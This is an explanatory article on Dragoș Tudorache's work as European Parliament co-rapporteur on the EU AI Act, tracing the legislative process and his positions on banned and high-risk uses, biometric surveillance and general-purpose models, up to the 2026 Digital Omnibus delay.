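# Dragoș Tudorache as European Parliament co-rapporteur on the EU AI Act

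## What was Tudorache's job on the AI Act, and how did the law pass?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of AI uses, allows a longer list only under strict conditions, and puts separate duties on companies that build general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two members of the European Parliament (MEPs), called co-rapporteurs, drafted Parliament's version and negotiated the final text with the EU's national governments. They were Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal in the Renew Europe group, and Brando Benifei, an Italian in the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group.

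Because of how EU laws are passed, a rapporteur has a great deal of influence over a bill but can decide almost nothing about it alone.

### How a proposal becomes EU law

The Commission writes the first draft, which Parliament and the Council then have to agree on. Voters elect Parliament's members directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the national governments. The two bodies decide "on an equal footing", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal.

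Parliament and the Council first settle their own positions. The Council's is called a general approach. In Parliament, a committee amends the bill and sends it to the plenary, the full assembly, and the text that the plenary adopts becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet privately, with the Commission present, in sessions called trilogues. Once they agree on a single text, Parliament and the Council each vote on it, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal.

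The rapporteur steers the bill through Parliament. He or she drafts the first set of amendments, looks for compromises with the shadow rapporteurs (the members who follow the bill for the other political groups) and negotiates for Parliament in the trilogues. But an amendment needs a majority in committee to go forward. The whole Parliament, not just the committees, also had to endorse the negotiating mandate before the AI Act's rapporteurs could open talks with the Council, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote. Parliament then had to approve whatever they agreed in the trilogues.

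Tudorache also had an unusual number of people to satisfy on this bill. Parliament normally gives a bill to one committee and one rapporteur, but the AI Act had two lead committees, and several more had a say over parts of the text. Tudorache blamed this arrangement for the slow pace in an interview printed in Lin's *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024). Dan Nechita, who ran Tudorache's office, put the number of MEPs working on the bill at about 40 in Transcend's *Field Trips* (2024). A parliamentary briefing, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, names twelve of them as shadow rapporteurs. The five groups without a rapporteur had two each, and S&D and Renew had one each. Renew's was the German liberal Svenja Hahn, so Tudorache also had to deal with a shadow from his own group.

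### Tudorache's route to the job

Tudorache is a lawyer. He became a judge in the Romanian city of Galați at 22 and left the bench after three years, he told Burcă in a May 2026 interview, *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*. Between 2015 and 2017 he held several posts in the Romanian government, including minister of the interior, according to IAPP's speaker profile, *Dragoş Tudorache*. His time at the ministry is relevant because police use of face recognition became one of the hardest subjects in the negotiations.

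He traces his interest in AI to those years, but accounts differ on what sparked it. In CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, a conversation at a Washington think tank while Parliament was still amending the bill, he recalled reading an article about how AI would change government when he was interior minister. Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI*, which summarises a magazine profile, credits *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the promise and dangers of AI, which Tudorache came across in 2015. He arrived in Parliament in 2019 wanting to work on the subject, though he told the CSIS audience that he did not know much about "the technicalities of AI".

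Tudorache first pushed for Parliament to set up a Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which he then chaired. AIDA began work in September 2020, held expert hearings and wrote a report that the plenary adopted on 3 May 2022. The Commission wrote the AI Act bill and other committees amended it, so Lin's introduction overstates its case in calling AIDA the organ that crafted the Act. In Lin's collection, Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official who worked for AIDA, describes its work as research and preparation. By his account, the political groups later chose negotiators for the bill who had gained experience on AIDA.

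Tudorache told CSIS that he "pitched to be the rapporteur" when the Commission published its proposal.

### Seven months over who should lead

Tudorache, who sat on the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), at first had no listed role on the AI Act. An early parliamentary briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, names the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) as the provisional lead, with Benifei as the only rapporteur and Hahn as the shadow rapporteur for Renew.

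The committees fought over the bill for seven months. On the evening of 1 December 2021, the chairs of the political groups ended the dispute by splitting the lead between IMCO and LIBE, as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported the next day. Ide-Kostic gives a milder reason for the late start, that AIDA had not finished its work. By that account, the groundwork was far enough along by the end of 2021, when the dispute also ended, so the dates cannot show whether the dispute or AIDA's unfinished work delayed the start more.

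The resulting pairing looks reversed, because a liberal spoke for the committee on fundamental rights, a subject Ide-Kostic associates more with the left, and a social democrat spoke for the committee on markets and business. Ide-Kostic presents this as deliberate balancing by the political groups, but that can be only partly right. Benifei already held the IMCO post before the dispute ended, so in December 2021 the groups could choose only his partner.

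The two committees held their first joint meeting on the bill on 25 January 2022. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reproduces the statements both men issued beforehand, and the content gives little sign of who wrote which. Benifei, the social democrat, singled out small firms and start-ups. Tudorache wanted to balance stronger fundamental rights with Europe's competitiveness.

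### One draft, two authors

The two rapporteurs shared the lead on the whole bill. Under Rule 58 of Parliament's rules of procedure, their committees debated and voted jointly on a single report, which carried both men's names. Both also led the talks with the Council.

Their staff did much of the detailed work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes Laura Caroli as Benifei's lead technical negotiator and policy adviser. Nechita, who was Tudorache's head of cabinet, claimed in his conversation with Transcend that the idea of an AI Office to supervise AI across the EU came from "our office". Aides have a motive to credit their own side, but Tudorache's remarks at CSIS lend the claim some support, because he was already describing his own amendments to create a central European body.

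Benifei and Tudorache (2022) proposed 309 amendments to the Commission's bill in their first joint text, *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, which came out on 20 April 2022. They wrote in the explanatory statement that the draft holds "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree". Both men therefore supported the measures it includes, such as a ban on predictive policing. If a measure is missing, perhaps neither wanted it, or perhaps one wanted it badly but failed to persuade the other in time.

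The disagreements came out in the next round, when MEPs could table their own amendments. On 30 June 2022 the committees debated about 3,000 of them, according to Agence Europe. Parltrack, a database of MEPs' work, lists 361 amendments under Tudorache's name in *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. These are separate from the joint draft and make up about one in eight of the total. The count overstates the number of distinct ideas, since several amendments come in pairs that make the same or nearly the same change to the same passage.

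This history limits what anyone can fairly attribute to Tudorache. His interviews, speeches and the amendments under his name are evidence of what he wanted. The April 2022 draft shows what he and Benifei were willing to propose together. The June 2023 mandate shows what a majority of Parliament would vote for, and the co-rapporteurs' job was to defend it whether or not each of them would have written it that way.

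### From mandate to deal

The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, while Parliament was still working through its amendments. Ide-Kostic attributes the delay in Parliament mainly to the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022, which forced MEPs to think harder about general-purpose models. European elections were due in June 2024. In a May 2023 interview, Agence Europe's *Despite "major battles" ahead, Dragoș Tudorache stresses need to complete future inter-institutional negotiations*, Tudorache stressed that the talks with the Council had to end before Parliament's term did.

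The IMCO and LIBE committees adopted the draft mandate on 11 May 2023. The plenary passed it on 14 June without changing the committees' text (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2023) and sent the file back to them for negotiation (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The first trilogue took place that evening. The committees list further rounds on 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October (European Parliament, 2024). Parliament's research service also mentions a September meeting in its history of the bill (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*).

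The last round of negotiations opened on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended in a deal late on Friday 8 December. The Council dates the agreement to 9 December, which is why sources give two dates. Ide-Kostic remembers the talks as three almost uninterrupted days, whereas Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* puts them at more than 37 hours. Parliament lists sittings on 6 and 8 December, so the negotiators probably took a break in between, and the 37 hours would then cover only the time they spent negotiating.

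Benifei and Tudorache led for Parliament. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led for the Council because Spain held its rotating presidency until the end of that year. Artigas was in effect conducting two negotiations, one with Parliament and one with the larger governments she represented, and Ide-Kostic credits her with winning the support of France and Germany. The Commission supported the talks, and Commissioner Thierry Breton joined the three negotiators at the press conference afterwards, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's release announcing the deal. Tudorache later said that police use of live biometric identification and the rules for foundation models stayed open to the end, with the foundation model rules unsettled until the last night.

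### The final votes

Both the member states' governments and Parliament still had to approve the political deal. *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote* (Clark, 2024) reported that the governments' ambassadors approved it in early February 2024, after doubts about French and German support. Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees approved it on 13 February and the plenary on 13 March. In the plenary debate, Tudorache called the Act "a starting point for a new model of governance built around technology", according to the European Parliament's release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

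Parliament and its committees had by then voted on the bill four times.

| Date | Who voted | On what | For | Against | Abstained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | IMCO and LIBE | Draft mandate | 84 | 7 | 12 | European Parliament |
| 14 June 2023 | Plenary | Mandate | 499 | 28 | 93 | European Parliament |
| 13 February 2024 | IMCO and LIBE | Deal with the Council | 71 | 8 | 7 | Agence Europe |
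| 13 March 2024 | Plenary | Final text | 523 | 46 | 49 | European Parliament |

The co-rapporteurs kept their majority after the compromise with the governments. Between the two plenary votes, support rose by 24 votes, opposition rose by 18, and abstentions fell by almost half. Readers cannot tell from the totals who changed position or why.

Lawyers and linguists then checked the text in all the EU's official languages. The Council adopted it unanimously on 21 May 2024, according to JURIST's *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation* (2024). This was just over two weeks before the European elections began. A footnote in Lin's collection wrongly dates the Council's adoption to 14 June. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June, it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its rules were to apply in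 stages, starting with the bans six months later. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into products.

By then Tudorache had moved to the European Commission, where he joined the staff of Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president, in 2024, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. The Commission lists him in Séjourné's cabinet as diplomatic adviser for economic security and tech sovereignty, with cloud and AI among the sectors he follows. It lists the omnibus packages under a colleague, Theresa-Sophie Stiegler.

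## Which uses of AI did Tudorache want banned, regulated or left alone?

At the CSIS event, Tudorache set out what he thought the Act should cover. Romanians of DC's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragoș Tudorache* (2022) lists the event for 19 September 2022. That was five months after he and Benifei published their joint draft and nine months before Parliament adopted its mandate, so he could still change the text.

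Tudorache asked the audience to picture a pyramid of risk. A few uses at the tip, such as systems that manipulate people with subliminal techniques, should be banned from the EU market. High-risk systems are the next level down, and companies may sell them if they meet certain requirements. A smaller tier holds applications such as deepfakes, which carry lighter duties but still need some transparency. Everything else stays unregulated. He put that share at 80 to 90 percent of all AI but gave no source for the figure.

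The pyramid was the Commission's design, and both co-rapporteurs accepted it. A system's tier depends on how it can affect people's rights and interests, so a single company can have systems in every tier. For example, the Commission's bill listed credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a bank may use AI to score loan applicants, but the provider has to document the system, enter it in an EU-wide database and explain to the bank how it works. If the bank rated people on their general social behaviour, it could violate the ban on social scoring. An advertisement with a deepfake of a celebrity would belong in the transparency tier. Software that predicts how much money each cash machine needs would be subject to no duties.

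Tudorache also wanted the duties to depend on a system's purpose. A developer who writes general code without giving it a particular use would have no obligations. Those would fall on the company that trains the code on data and turns it into, say, a credit scorer.

### Where he wanted to spare companies

Tudorache told CSIS that, as a liberal, his big objective was to avoid stifling innovation, so he wanted a precise definition of AI. Critics thought the Commission's first definition came close to covering software in general. Some MEPs were content with a broad definition because the lists of banned and high-risk uses would do most to limit the law's scope. Others wanted a narrow one so that companies could tell whether the law applied to them.

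Tudorache wanted to keep the definition of AI close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, so that Europe and its partners would share a vocabulary. The co-rapporteurs' joint draft did not follow the OECD's definition closely. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint statement by several organisations, praised them for keeping the definition broad. In June 2023, however, Tudorache told the plenary that all political groups had agreed on a definition aligned with the OECD's, according to the European Parliament's record of the debate, *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023). The final law also follows the OECD's wording closely.

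Tudorache supported self-assessment just as firmly. Under this approach, a provider checks its own system against the requirements without an outside certifier. He saw outside certification as an extra burden on companies that the EU wanted to encourage. Other MEPs replied that outside checks give a better guarantee that companies comply, and he acknowledged that he would have to find a balance. The final law mostly matches his position. The provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, assesses it internally, and outside bodies have a role mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need certification.

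His proposed exemption for "industrial AI" had less success. Greg Allen, who moderated the CSIS event, described a company that makes general image-recognition software, another that adapts it to inspect parts for rust, and a factory or power plant that uses it. Tudorache replied that all three would escape regulation because the software uses no personal data and does not affect individuals' interests.

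That was too hasty, at least for the power plant, because the Commission's high-risk list included safety components in the supply of electricity. Benifei and Tudorache had proposed widening that entry. They had also written that no AI system "should be excluded ex-ante" through exceptions for particular types of AI. The industrial exemption therefore looks like Tudorache's personal position. The final law contains no general exemption for industrial AI.

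The last of his pro-business measures was the sandbox, in which a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The Commission's bill already included sandboxes, but Tudorache called them "a bit of an afterthought". He wanted them at national, regional and municipal level, and across borders, so that a young engineer could use one as easily as a large firm. Regulators would also pass on what they learned to the people who update the rules.

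Tudorache thought a company might discover in a sandbox that its system needed more or fewer safeguards than it had expected. His example of a system that needed more was software that helps banks analyse clients' credit risk. The example was odd because the bill already listed credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a developer would hardly need a sandbox to learn that. The December 2023 deal kept sandboxes and made national authorities responsible for setting them up.

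### What he and Benifei added in April 2022

The joint draft made the law stricter in several places. Its one new ban was on predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. The Commission had classed systems that estimate a person's risk of offending as high-risk. Benifei and Tudorache proposed banning them, arguing that they conflict with the presumption of innocence.

The proposed ban covered predictions about people but not about places. In Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*, campaigners welcomed the proposal but objected to that gap. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, argued that software that marks neighbourhoods as crime risks can increase discriminatory policing of poor and racialised communities.

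Parliament's mandate closed the gap by covering systems based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. Tudorache told the plenary that month: "We don't want predictive policing in the European Union, full stop." The final law is much narrower. Under Article 5, a prediction that a person will commit a crime is banned only if it is based solely on profiling or personality traits, and predictions about places are not covered. The ban also does not apply when police use the software to support an officer's assessment that is already based on facts linked to a crime. The day after the negotiators reached their deal, the campaigner Daniel Leufer complained that a leaked version of the ban "wouldn't ban any existing system", in a post reproduced in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*.

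The draft also lengthened the high-risk list. The co-rapporteurs proposed to add:

- systems that significantly affect children's personal development, for example through personalised education;
- systems that help decide who is eligible for health or life insurance;
- patient triage in emergency healthcare;
- systems that parties, candidates or public authorities use to influence votes, and systems that count ballots;
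- AI-written text that passes for human work, such as news articles;
- deepfakes of real people.

They also deleted the Commission's proposed exemption for small providers that built credit-scoring systems for their own use. A small lender with a home-made system would then face the same duties as a large bank, which is in slight tension with Tudorache's concern for small firms. The co-rapporteurs argued that "high-risk" should not be read as "undesirable", because a system that met the requirements would earn more trust and sell better. Tudorache likewise said at CSIS that high-risk AI was "not bad AI".

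Parliament's mandate kept voter influence on the list of high-risk uses and added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms. The final list includes voter influence, health and life insurance, and emergency triage, but it has no entry for recommender systems and no general entry for systems that shape children's development. For deepfakes and some AI-written texts, the final Act requires only disclosure.

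### Face recognition in public places

Tudorache changed his mind about remote biometric identification. The Commission had proposed to ban police, with some exceptions, from using it live in public places. The proposed ban did not cover identification from recordings or use by anyone other than the police.

In 2021 Tudorache said he did not believe a ban on biometric mass surveillance was the right approach, according to *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* by the campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face. Benifei had publicly and strongly supported a ban by the time their joint draft came out, EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* noted. Computer Weekly reported that the two left the subject out of the draft because they could not agree.

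Two months later, Tudorache and Benifei were much closer. In the amendments of June 2022, Tudorache backed a ban, without exceptions, on live identification in public places by both public and private bodies. Benifei also wanted to ban identification from recordings, but Tudorache did not back that.

That September, Tudorache said "the mood has changed" and most of his group now supported a ban, because exceptions for the police would be very hard to control, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, which relies on reporting by Politico. The article calls this a U-turn from earlier in 2022, when he had seen a legitimate role for face recognition in police work. His June amendments show that he had already changed his position by then. He cited both the difficulty of controlling exceptions and his group's support for a ban,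 and it is hard to tell which mattered more to him.

The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, opposed the ban. The committees held a separate vote on it in May 2023. The rapporteurs had expected a close result, but the ban passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported that the EPP was still pressing for exceptions the day before the plenary vote, and that one speaker in the debate accused the other groups of refusing to use AI to protect children and catch criminals. Tudorache said in the same debate that mass surveillance was what China did, "not us".

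The plenary kept the ban on all live identification in public places. Its mandate also restricted identification from recordings to law enforcement, which could use it only to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's approval. Tudorache therefore had to defend a stricter text on recordings than the one he had proposed.

Tudorache was already preparing for a compromise in October 2023. He told Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, that Parliament wanted "a hard ban on use in public places", while the Council was seeking exceptions for law enforcement. He added that the EPP and others thought the ban went too far, and that the negotiators had to consider all views because Parliament would have to approve the result. He said no institution should negotiate from red lines. By November Parliament was considering allowing limited live identification in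 return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

That is roughly how it ended. Under the December deal, as the European Parliament summarised it, police may identify people live in public places for these purposes:

- to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat;
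- to locate or identify suspects in listed crimes, including murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime.

A judge has to approve the use beforehand, and the police have to limit it in time and place. For recordings, the deal allowed only a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

Tudorache defended the result in general terms. In the European Parliament's announcement of the deal, he said the Act gave citizens and democracies "strong safeguards" against public authorities that misuse technology. When Parliament approved the law, he said in Renew Europe's *AI Act Parliament approves landmark deal for world's first horizontal AI laws* (2024) that the lasting link between AI and fundamental values was perhaps the Act's most important accomplishment.

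Civil liberties groups saw the same deal as a defeat. In a statement after the talks, Amnesty International called the failure to ban public mass surveillance a devastating global precedent. It also criticised lawmakers for letting European companies export systems that would be illegal at home. Chander of EDRi acknowledged limited gains for human rights but described the deal as mostly a shell of the law Europe needed.

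Patrick Breyer, a German MEP who sat with the Greens, made a more specific objection. He argued that because more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, the authorities could always find a reason to watch any public place. The requirement to limit each use in time and place is meant to prevent this, but its effect depends on how readily judges approve one request after another. Tudorache's general assurance about safeguards does not show how strict judges will be.

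The rules for recordings caused a second dispute. In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, La Quadrature du Net accused the negotiators of severely weakening these rules in the "technical" talks after the deal. Svenja Hahn, the shadow rapporteur from Tudorache's own group, made a similar charge in Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, saying that police would be able to search recordings without a court's approval and that the December agreement had not included this change.

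The published law supports much of Hahn's complaint. Under Article 26, an administrative authority can give the approval instead of a court, although a court must be able to review its decision. Police may also request approval up to 48 hours after they start, and they need no approval for a first identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime.

Tech Policy Press' *One year on, EU AI Act collides with new political reality* blames European legislators for Hungary's decision to allow face recognition at Pride marches and for Austria's use of it against climate activists. The blame is only partly fair. Attending a march is not among the crimes for which the Act permits live identification, so the Hungarian case depends heavily on whether the police match faces live or afterwards. The criticism is stronger for matching faces in recordings, where the Act's rules are looser.

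### A way off the high-risk list

A system on the high-risk list can be used in a sensitive area and still do something trivial. Article 6 therefore exempts a listed system from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and only carries out a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for a later assessment.

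The filter would not exempt the bank's credit scorer. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring an applicant's finances is profiling. A tool that only sorted incoming loan documents by type could be exempt.

Tudorache told Fleming-Jones that the filter was less contentious than the other open questions, since Parliament and the Council both accepted that the duties needed some qualification. Digital rights groups warned that it gives developers a say in whether their own systems count as high-risk, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The provider does decide this first, though it has to document its reasons. With self-assessment, many companies therefore decide both whether the duties apply to them and whether they have met them.

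### His positions and the outcome

| Subject | Tudorache's stated position | June 2023 mandate | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Close to the OECD's | Aligned with the OECD's | Close to the OECD's |
| Compliance checks | Self-assessment | Self-assessment for most listed systems | Self-assessment for most listed systems |
| Industrial AI | Exempt if it does not affect individuals | No general exemption | No general exemption |
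| Predictive policing | Ban; the joint draft covered individuals only | Ban, including predictions about places | Narrow ban, individuals only |
| Live identification in public | Against a ban in 2021, for a full ban from June 2022 | Full ban | Ban with exceptions for police |
| Identification from recordings | No ban in his June 2022 amendments | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk; police usually need approval, which can come afterwards |
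| Influencing voters | High-risk, jointly with Benifei | High-risk | High-risk |

### The 2026 delay

Some of these rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament said the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. The Omnibus also gives national authorities until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

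The Omnibus also exempts products under the EU's machinery regulation from direct application of the AI Act, and instead lets the Commission add safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules. This partly achieves what Tudorache wanted for industrial AI, but on different grounds, since his test was whether a system affects individuals.

In May 2026, a few weeks before the Council gave the delay its final approval, Burcă reported on an online discussion Tudorache had held with young people. Tudorache argued that Europe could not rely on companies' promises. He recalled that the EU had once asked social media platforms to act against terrorist propaganda under a voluntary code. He said that all of them agreed, but ten years later they were still not doing enough. He answered the objection that rules hold back innovation by saying that carmakers, airlines and drug companies innovate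 under strict rules, and that people trust their products because of those rules.

Tudorache used a bank loan to show what the Act is for. A customer whose interest rate depends on an algorithm should have some guarantee that biased training data will not make the loan more expensive than a neighbour's, and should have a way to challenge the result. He said Europeans should feel safer than Americans because they know that algorithms on their market come with such guarantees. The Act's main guarantees for credit scoring now start in December 2027. Until then, the customer has to rely on other laws, such as data protection rules, and on whatever the bank does voluntarily.

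## How did Tudorache's position on general-purpose AI change?

The risk pyramid sorts AI systems by what people use them for. That works badly for a large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, because its developer does not pick one use. The same model can summarise a contract, write a poem or rank job applicants. In 2022 Tudorache argued that someone who writes general code should have no duties under the Act. By the end of 2023 he was negotiating duties aimed at the companies that build general-purpose models.

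### Liability follows the purpose

In their joint draft of April 2022, Benifei and Tudorache ruled out advance exemptions for types of AI, including general-purpose AI. A provider that could not meet its obligations for objective reasons could agree to share them with the users of its system. The co-rapporteurs went no further, and Open Future, which tracked the bill's treatment of such models, notes that the draft contains no amendments on general-purpose AI. Refusing exemptions would also have placed little burden on developers, since the duties still applied only to banned uses, high-risk uses and uses that require transparency.

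Speaking for himself at CSIS that September, Tudorache called the writer of general code "regulation free". MEPs were adding the term "significant change" to describe a company training the code on data and giving it a risky purpose. Liability would then move to that company.

Suppose a laboratory builds a general language model, a software firm adapts it to rank job applicants, and an employer buys the result. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the software firm has to test the product, document it and explain it to the employer. The laboratory has none of these duties because it didn't choose to use the model for recruitment. This division makes sense because the software firm knows what the product is for, while the laboratory would have to foresee thousands of products to take responsibility for them all.

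The software firm cannot inspect the model it has bought. If the model ranks women lower because of patterns in its training text, the firm has a duty to deal with the bias, but only the laboratory has the text and the means to retrain the model, and it has no such duty.

Tudorache's wording did not quite fit this case either, because he was describing untrained code, whereas a laboratory trains its model on vast amounts of data before anyone adapts it. But he also accepted his moderator's general point that regulation should apply to the company that adapts generic software, not the one that makes it. He therefore seems to have meant the argument to cover finished general-purpose software as well.

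### Before or after ChatGPT?

Tudorache dates his change of mind to the autumn of 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his 2024 interview in Lin's collection, he recalled that MEPs first considered classing general-purpose models as high-risk. They concluded that the category did not suit such models and that including them would disturb the rules for everything else on the high-risk list, so they chose a special regime. ChatGPT's release then helped them work out what the rules should be. Ide-Kostic attributes the change mostly to ChatGPT.

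The dates do not rule out Tudorache's version. MEPs were debating general-purpose AI as early as the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. But he made the "regulation free" argument on 19 September, so he would have had to revise it within weeks. By March 2023, the group reports, he and Benifei had proposed adding systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, to the high-risk list. This is close to the approach he remembers Parliament dropping the previous autumn. MEPs probably had the idea of a special regime before ChatGPT but worked out most of its content afterwards.

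The Council adopted its general approach in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. It would have required general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but left the Commission to decide later how to apply them. A provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. Corporate Europe Observatory links the postponement to lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the responsibility to fall on the businesses that use their models. Tudorache told Lin's interviewer that the Council's mandate had nothing on foundation models, which was true of the models themselves but not of general-purpose systems.

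On 17 April 2023, according to Agence Europe, the two co-rapporteurs and ten other MEPs working on the bill published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, had just called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. Tudorache, Benifei and colleagues (2023) shared some of the institute's concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements" and did not back a pause. They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit to agree on principles for developing and controlling very powerful AI.

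The letter's signatories described the AI Act as a tool for specific high-risk uses and committed to adding rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". This publicly broke with the idea that regulation should depend only on an AI system's purpose, and it had support from the centre-right EPP to the Greens. On the same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed making companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, according to four unnamed sources quoted by ThePrint.

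### What Parliament wanted from developers

Parliament's June 2023 mandate defined a foundation model by its broad training data, its general output and the wide range of tasks to which people can adapt it, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* explained. Before releasing one, a provider would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
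- use only datasets that it had checked for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- limit and measure its use of energy and other resources;
- give companies that build on the model technical documentation and clear instructions;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Breaches could cost a foundation-model provider up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*.

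In the recruitment example, the laboratory would now have to check its data for bias and give the software firm the information it needed, while the software firm would keep its own duties. Tudorache still accepted part of the value-chain argument, but no longer that responsibility began only with the company that chose a risky purpose.

He later told Lin's interviewer that large American developers claimed foundation models needed no regulation because nobody had designed them for a risky purpose, so the responsibility lay further down the chain. He counted this among the arguments meant "to mainly escape altogether responsibility". He had made a very similar argument himself in Washington in 2022.

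### Narrowing the target

The mandate covered foundation models of any size, but by October 2023 Tudorache wanted to narrow that scope. When Fleming-Jones asked him whether the rules might disappear in the negotiations, he replied, "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears." He did expect the negotiators to change which models the rules covered. He said the term "foundation model" had come to include smaller models, and Parliament needed technical criteria to identify the most powerful ones. ChatGPT, he said, would certainly remain covered.

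He presented this as better targeting and said he did not think the solution was to reduce the responsibility on foundation models. For a developer whose model fell outside the new criteria, however, better targeting would have much the same effect as reduced responsibility.

By then the Commission had suggested a two-tier compromise, with light rules for most foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. The Spanish presidency pursued a similar approach in the Council. On 8 November the co-rapporteurs' offices sent MEPs a joint reaction to the presidency's first draft. Ten days later the three largest EU economies rejected the whole approach.

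### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

In a joint paper of 18 November, the French, German and Italian governments asked for a code of conduct instead of legal obligations. Developers would publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body could write guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

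Their argument of principle was that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, made the same case in a post that Willison (2023) reproduced. He argued that lawmakers ban malware but do not regulate the programming language C, even though people can write malware in it. He similarly described a language model as "an engine devoid of usage" and argued that the law should deal with what people do with it.

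Europe had few companies that could compete with the American laboratories, so the governments also wanted rules under which "European players can emerge", in the words of the paper, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*. A large company can absorb legal costs that a start-up cannot, so strict duties might protect the companies already in the lead. Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, named the German developer Aleph Alpha as one that might struggle, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. He said on another occasion that excellent rules would be little use if Europe had no AI companies. German officials also said it was too early to write detailed rules for a technology that was still changing.

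These are serious arguments, and the first is nearly the one Tudorache made in 2022. But Mensch's comparison has a weakness, because the language C contains no training data, whereas a language model has absorbed text that may be private, biased or under copyright before anyone uses it. Earlier in 2023, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, similarly argued that lawmakers can deal with some risks, such as privacy violations during data collection, only by regulating the models themselves, TIME reported. France had also taken a different position in May 2022, when it held the Council presidency and proposed rules for such models regardless of their use.

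Benifei answered the three governments. "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models," he told Briganti (2023), in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*. He wanted clear obligations backed by sanctions, because companies had no incentive to keep rules they had set for themselves. He also cited the OpenAI board's recent dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, as proof that the companies building these models could be unstable. Like Tudorache in October, he was willing to limit the rules' scope.

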